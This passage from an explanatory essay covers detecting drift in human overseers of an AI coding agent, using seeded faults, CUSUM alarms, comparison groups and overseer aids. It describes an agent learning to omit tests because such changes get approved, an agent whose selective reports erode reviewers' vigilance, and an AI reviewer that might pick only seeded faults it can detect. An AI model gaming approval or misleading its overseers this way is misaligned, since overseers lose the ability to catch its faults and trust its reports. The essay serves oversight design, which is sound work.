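Seeded cases can become misleading as the agent adapts, even if the overseer never recognises one. Suppose an engineer catches 90 per cent of nine types of fault but only 10 per cent of a tenth, which is missing tests for a bank server that doesn't respond. If the company seeds equal numbers of each type, she catches 82 per cent. This figure is accurate at first, because the agent's real faults are also spread equally. But changes without those tests keep getting approved, so the agent learns to omit the tests more often, until the tenth type makes up half of its faults. The engineer now catches only 50 per cent of the real faults, while she still catches 82 per cent of the seeded ones.

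Her judgement hasn't changed in this example, so a test of her alone would correctly show no drift even as oversight got much worse. To keep the test accurate, the company would have to draw new seeded faults from the agent's recent failures, including those discovered only after approval.

Rotation has an advantage here because a new auditor brings different habits, and a client who has learned to satisfy the old auditor has to learn what satisfies the new one. A new engineer should help in the same way if she happens to test for a bank server that doesn't respond. She will help less if she trained in the same team and learned to skip the same checks.

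## What a check on change over time needs

After eight weeks with an AI agent, an engineer may have become more lenient, stricter or better informed, and her approval rate alone won't show which. Test cases like those exam boards and airports use would show whether she still catches faults, but not whether the agent caused any change. A full check on change over time needs six parts.

| Part | In the code-review example | What the company can't tell without it |
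|---|---|---|
| A baseline from before exposure | The engineer judges seeded changes before she sees any of the agent's work | Whether she changed or was always this lenient |
| A record that links her sessions | The agent's messages, her decisions and the repair log, all under one identifier | Whether many small influences reached the same person |
| A repeated measure of the person | New seeded changes and a few questions every month | Whether her beliefs, trust or standards moved |
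| A comparison group | Engineers who work with no AI, or with another system | Whether the agent caused the change |
| An alarm rule that accumulates evidence | A running total of small deviations | Whether a slight but steady shift is more than chance |
| An unexposed reviewer | An engineer from another team judges a sample of approved changes | Whether the change is for the worse |

The check needs a baseline recorded before the first working day with the agent, because one of the changes in the companionship trial had already happened by the first weekly survey. An early record doesn't settle which baseline is the right one, but nobody can create that record afterwards.

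AI developers have begun to monitor sequences of actions as well as single ones, and they could use their logs to supply the AI's part of the linked record, but the overseer's employer has to supply the overseer's part.

The monthly questions can be short. The engineer estimates the agent's failure rate, and the company checks her estimate against the repair log. Her catch rate on seeded faults shows how well her ordinary reviews work. Asking her about any fault she missed helps show whether she trusted the agent too much or had lowered her standard.

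The check includes an unexposed reviewer because an alarm shows only that something changed. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, a study of hospital births, found 27 babies in a year with low Apgar scores (a quick rating of a newborn's condition), ten more than expected. But the study warns that an alarm doesn't necessarily mean worse care, and that any investigation should begin by checking the data. For code, the reviewer should see the changes, the written requirements and the repair log, but not the agent's reports, which would gradually make her an exposed reviewer too.

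### An alarm rule for small, steady changes

Factories and hospitals often use an alarm rule called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Let $x(t)$ be how lenient the overseer was in week $t$, measured in standard deviations above her baseline average. The rule keeps a running total that starts at zero:

$$S(t) = \max(0,\; S(t-1) + x(t) - k)$$

Each week the company adds the new score to the running total and subtracts a small allowance, $k$, so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. If the total falls below zero, the company resets it to zero. Otherwise, a run of strict weeks could push the total so low that it would hide later leniency. The company investigates when the total passes a limit, $h$. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, advises setting $k$ to half the shift one wants to detect quickly.

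In the invented series below, $k$ is 0.5 and $h$ is 4. The engineer starts to drift in week 5.

| Week | $x(t)$ | $S(t-1) + x(t) - k$ | $S(t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 4.2 (alarm) |

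No single week stands out, so a rule that flagged only scores above 3 would never have raised an alarm. The series also shows roughly when the change began and how large it is. The total has stayed above zero since week 3, and the scores since then average 1.0.

A higher limit means fewer false alarms but a longer wait. SAS, a statistics software company, publishes tables of this trade-off. These are the average waits in weeks when $k$ is 0.5:

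| Limit $h$ | Until a false alarm, if she hasn't changed | To catch a shift of 1 standard deviation | To catch a shift of half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 6 | 17 |
| 4 | 335 | 8 | 27 |
| 5 | 931 | 10 | 38 |

With a limit of 4, monitoring one engineer would produce a false alarm about every six years, and a company with 50 engineers would get one about every seven weeks. Raising the limit to 5 increases the company's interval to 19 weeks and delays detection of a one-standard-deviation shift by only two weeks.

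Judging each week separately takes much longer to catch small shifts. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chart that flags only scores more than 3 standard deviations from the baseline takes 44 weeks on average to catch a shift of 1 standard deviation. A CUSUM that covers shifts in both directions takes 10 weeks and gives slightly fewer false alarms. The single-score chart is a little faster for a sudden shift of 3 standard deviations, so factories often run both charts. An overseer's employer could do the same, and should check for shifts in both directions because overseers can also become too strict.

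These averages are for a shift that happens all at once. If the engineer became more lenient by 0.1 standard deviations every week, and her scores had no random variation, the total would not pass 4 until week 14. By then she would be 1.4 standard deviations more lenient than at the start.

The averages also hold only if the baseline is exact and the weekly scores are unrelated. Correlation between scores makes false alarms more common, as it does for messages, and so does an inexact baseline. A baseline averaged from 16 early scores has a standard error of 0.25. If it is too strict by that much, an engineer who hasn't changed will set off a false alarm every 77 weeks on average, instead of every 335.

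### Detectors on hundred-turn conversations

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested CUSUM and four other detectors on long conversations with AI. The study tracked the accuracy of the models' reasoning and involved no human overseers. Three fairly small models each went through 30 dialogues of 100 turns, keeping track of something like the stock in several warehouses. Every turn had an exact right answer.

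When the models worked from the full transcript, their accuracy fell from about 60 per cent in the first five turns to about 10 per cent after turn 20, even when the questions didn't get harder. The detectors need a stable period to define normal behaviour, but there wasn't one because the decline began at the first turn. An overseer who starts to drift on her first day would present the same problem.

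Şenol also ran the dialogues with a correct summary of the current state in place of the transcript. This prevented the collapse, so the detectors only had to find scheduled changes in difficulty. The main CUSUM test caught 6 of 18 changes in one model and 1 of 18 in another within 33 turns. It missed so many partly because it averaged 20 turns at a time and ignored the first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40. A later version without that delay caught more, but its false-alarm rate rose when Şenol applied thresholds from one model to the others.

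Much of the difficulty is that one conversation reveals little. In simulations with a 5 per cent false-alarm target, a single conversation gave an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy only when the fall was about 50 percentage points. Pooling six conversations reduced the detectable fall to 20 points, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10. This limit should also apply to people, because it depends on the number of right and wrong answers, not on who gives them.

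Indirect signs of quality were slow and also misleading. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61 to 8 per cent, repeated samples of its answers became more alike, and its reasoning remained nearly as free of contradictions as before. A company that measured only an overseer's consistency could be misled in the same way, because someone who approves everything is perfectly consistent. The check therefore needs cases with known answers.

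### How many seeded cases it takes

Suppose the engineer catches 90 per cent of seeded faults before exposure and 80 per cent later. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this fall, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the company needs this many cases in each period:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2 \times 0.85 \times 0.15} + 0.84\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.2}\right)^2}{(0.9 - 0.8)^2} \approx 200.$$

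At 20 minutes a review, that is about 67 hours in each period. The test reviews would also outnumber the 160 real changes she reviews in eight weeks. Most companies would not accept spending this much time testing one person.

Measuring the baseline as precisely as the later period adds to the number of cases needed. If the company already knew that the engineer catches 90 per cent, about 70 new cases would be enough to test only for a fall. Hospitals can reduce the number further by updating a CUSUM after every operation, an approach that *Development of a Charting Method to Monitor the Individual Performance of Surgeons* contrasts with a single yearly assessment.

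For outcomes that are either good or bad, *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives a version that scores each case by how much more likely its outcome would be at the worse rate. If the share missed is expected to rise from 10 per cent to 20 per cent, each miss adds $\ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69$ and each catch subtracts 0.12. With a limit of 3, this rule would detect the change after a little over 50 cases on average and give a false alarm about once in 600 cases. The company has to guess the size of the change in advance, and Gomon, Putter and colleagues (2022) warn in *CGR-CUSUM* that a wrong guess can cause false alerts.

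Pooling results across overseers spreads the work. If everyone drifted by the same amount, it would be enough for 20 engineers to judge ten seeded cases each per period. But people drift by different amounts, so the company needs more than 20 engineers to estimate the average drift.

Graded ratings give more information per case. The engineer rates how ready a change is for release instead of only approving or rejecting it. If her ratings follow a normal distribution and she approves everything above a fixed line, a fall in the share she catches from 90 to 80 per cent corresponds to a shift of 0.44 standard deviations in her ratings. Detecting that shift takes about 80 cases in each period.

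The table combines these options. The rows for 30 overseers assume that the standard deviation of individual changes is as large as the average change.

| Design | Seeded cases per person in each period | Hours per person in each period |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer, caught or missed | 200 | 67 |
| One overseer, graded ratings | 80 | 27 |
| 30 overseers, caught or missed | 10 | 3.3 |
| 30 overseers, graded ratings | 4 | 1.3 |

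Eighty minutes per person is practical, but the result is a group average. A company could learn from it whether a new agent tends to change its reviewers, but not which reviewer needs help. Graded ratings can also shift because people use the scale differently, even if what they would approve hasn't changed.

Longer periods help less than one might expect, because averaging hides part of the decline. If the catch rate falls steadily from 90 to 80 per cent over a year, it averages 87.5 per cent in the first half and 82.5 in the second. Detecting this 5-point difference takes about 800 cases in each half. Short blocks of tests at the beginning and end of the year would need far fewer cases, but would not show what happened in between.

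### Separating the agent's influence from other causes

A fall in the catch rate doesn't show what caused it. A comparison group helps because it is exposed to some of the same possible causes. Suppose the company randomly assigns its engineers to three groups. One reviews code written by people. The other two review the same changes from the same agent, but one gets the agent's usual reports and the other gets a plain table of successes and failures. All three groups judge the same seeded faults.

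| Group | Caught before | Caught after eight weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 90% | 94% | +4 |
| Agent, with a plain table of results | 90% | 87% | −3 |
| Agent, with its usual reports | 90% | 80% | −10 |

Subtracting one group's change from another's is called difference-in-differences. The engineers without AI improved by 4 points, presumably through practice with the seeded faults. Practice should also have helped the engineers who worked with the agent and its usual reports, but they declined by 10 points, so working that way lowered their performance by 14 points.

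The agent may also have improved over the eight weeks, which would give engineers a good reason to check less. But any improvement would apply equally to both groups that reviewed its work, so it can't explain the 7-point difference between them. The reports are the likely cause. The other 7 points come from working with this agent even when its reports are plain, and could reflect earned trust, rarer faults or boredom. Whether that loss matters depends on how often the agent now fails and how much harm each failure does.

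The calculation assumes that all three groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Random assignment makes this plausible. If engineers choose whether to use the agent, the most relaxed ones may choose it first, and they may have been getting more relaxed anyway. A company that can't withhold the agent for long could introduce it to teams at different times, in random order, and use the later teams as a comparison group for the earlier ones. Engineers with the plain table may also hear colleagues praise the agent, which would make the groups look more alike than they should.

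Comparing changes between groups takes more data than comparing two periods. To detect the 7-point difference between the agent groups, the company would need about 730 seeded cases per group in each period, or nearly 400 with graded ratings. Few companies have enough reviewers for that. An AI developer could run such a study with several customers before release, and each customer could then do the smaller before-and-after test.

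### Aids for the overseer

These checks find drift after it has begun. Three experiments from 2026 tested ways to make people more aware of a system's behaviour or aims while they use it.

In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (May 2026), Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn built a display that reads a chatbot's internal activity before each reply. It shows scores for six traits, including sycophancy and empathy, and charts how each has changed since the conversation began. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (August 2026), Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a notice that quoted a chatbot's instructions to persuade. Smith and colleagues' interface, which marks manipulative tactics, followed in October.

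| Aid | Participants | Length of the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display of the model's traits | 246 | Two 10-minute chats, with the display only in the second | Error in judging the model about a third of a standard deviation lower than without a display |
| Notice of persuasive intent | 1,500 | One chat of 2 to 6 turns | Attitudes moved 6.3 points, compared with 12.6 without a notice |
| Tags on manipulative tactics | 488 | One chat of 7 to 10 messages | Beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, compared with 15.3 without tags |

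In the display experiment, everyone had the first chat without help, and a control group had the second without help too, so practice can't explain the advantage of the display. The control group's confidence that they could predict the model rose by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, although their predictions were no better. A company that asked its overseers only how well they understood their AI might mistake a similar rise in confidence for better understanding.

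A display that updated after every message outperformed one that showed only the starting scores by another third of a standard deviation. But Karny and colleagues judged accuracy against the same internal scores that the display showed, so people who relied on the display would do well even if the scores were wrong. One participant ignored the display, read the replies and called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic". They counted this as a large error because the model's internal empathy score was negative throughout, though it isn't obvious that the score was more accurate than the participant's judgment.

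The display also highlights whichever trait moved most since the last message. It may never highlight a trait that moves slightly every time, so the user would have to find the slow change on the chart herself.

The tags had the largest effect, but they depended on information that an overseer wouldn't normally have. Smith and colleagues had the chatbot plan which tactic to use before each reply, and took the tags from its plan. They had first tried to identify tactics from the text of the replies, but two of the researchers agreed only moderately on 100 replies, and an AI classifier's agreement with them was close to chance. With that classifier, many tags would have been wrong, and the benefit could have been much smaller. People's confidence rose by about 11 points with or without the tags.

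The notice of intent is simpler, and it halved the shift in attitudes. A label that disclosed only that the chatbot was an AI made no meaningful difference. Since August 2026, EU law has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI, but in this experiment at least 98 per cent of participants knew that even without a label.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a notice of intent is reliable only if the company writing it is honest. There may also be nothing to disclose to an overseer. If training for approval produced the uneven reports in the code-review example, nobody instructed the AI to persuade her, and an accurate notice would give her false reassurance.

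None of these aids has been tested for longer than 20 minutes of conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that their notice may lose its effect as people get used to it, and an engineer who sees the same tag on hundreds of reports could easily stop reading it. All three aids also describe the AI, and none shows the overseer how she has changed. Comparing her estimate of the failure rate with the repair log each month would show her this with little effort, and it would be worth testing over several months.

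### Objections to testing overseers

Staff may reasonably object to a record of which files they open, how long they read and what they ask, because an employer could use it to discipline them or set their pay. Skilled professionals can be closely monitored, whether or not they welcome it. *Assessment of operator performance during oocyte retrievals*, for example, used a CUSUM to follow senior physicians, with a limit that gave an adequate physician a 1.7 per cent chance of a false alarm. To ease these concerns, a company could keep only the results of the seeded cases, show them to the overseer first, and agree in advance that an alarm leads to a second reader rather than a penalty.

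This would also give better data, because an engineer whose pay depends on seeded cases will start looking for them. It doesn't remove the conflict, though. Group averages would protect privacy, but a check meant to help a particular overseer has to identify her.

Overseers may learn to recognise the tests, as airport screeners can. The company can measure this by letting engineers mark any change they suspect is a test. If they mark 30 per cent of the seeded changes and 5 per cent of the real ones, the seeded changes look different, and the measured catch rate probably overstates how well engineers catch real faults. New faults based on the agent's recent failures would be harder to recognise as tests. The company must also remove every seeded fault before release, whatever the engineer decides, without revealing which changes were tests.

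Small teams can't collect enough cases to detect a modest change. Three engineers with ten cases each have 30 per period, which is about enough to detect a fall from 90 to 60 per cent. A fall that large is still worth detecting. Several small companies could also share seeded cases and pool their results.

Small numbers also make it hard to estimate how often the alarm goes off falsely. Şenol, who had only two pooled streams without a scheduled change for each model, calculates that even if neither had set off an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could have been as high as 78 per cent. By the same formula, a company would need to see no alarms among 59 stable overseers to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 5 per cent. A small team should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to have someone else read a few recent approvals.

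A second AI can judge every change without getting tired, which would help with the shortage of reviewers, but it may share the first system's blind spots, especially if the same company trained both on similar ratings. Suppose the engineer and the AI reviewer each miss 20 per cent of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, 4 per cent of faults get past both. If the AI misses half of the faults that she misses, 10 per cent do. Seeded cases can measure this overlap, provided that people choose the faults. If the AI reviewer chose them, it might leave out the ones it can't detect.

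An AI reviewer also shouldn't read the agent's reports, because the same selective evidence that misled the engineer could mislead it. The models in Şenol's study did far better with a short, correct summary than with the whole transcript, which suggests giving the reviewer the code, the requirements and the repair log, and starting it afresh each time. The company could also keep one version of the reviewer unchanged for a year so that the reviewer itself doesn't drift, but someone would have to give it any requirements that changed during that year.
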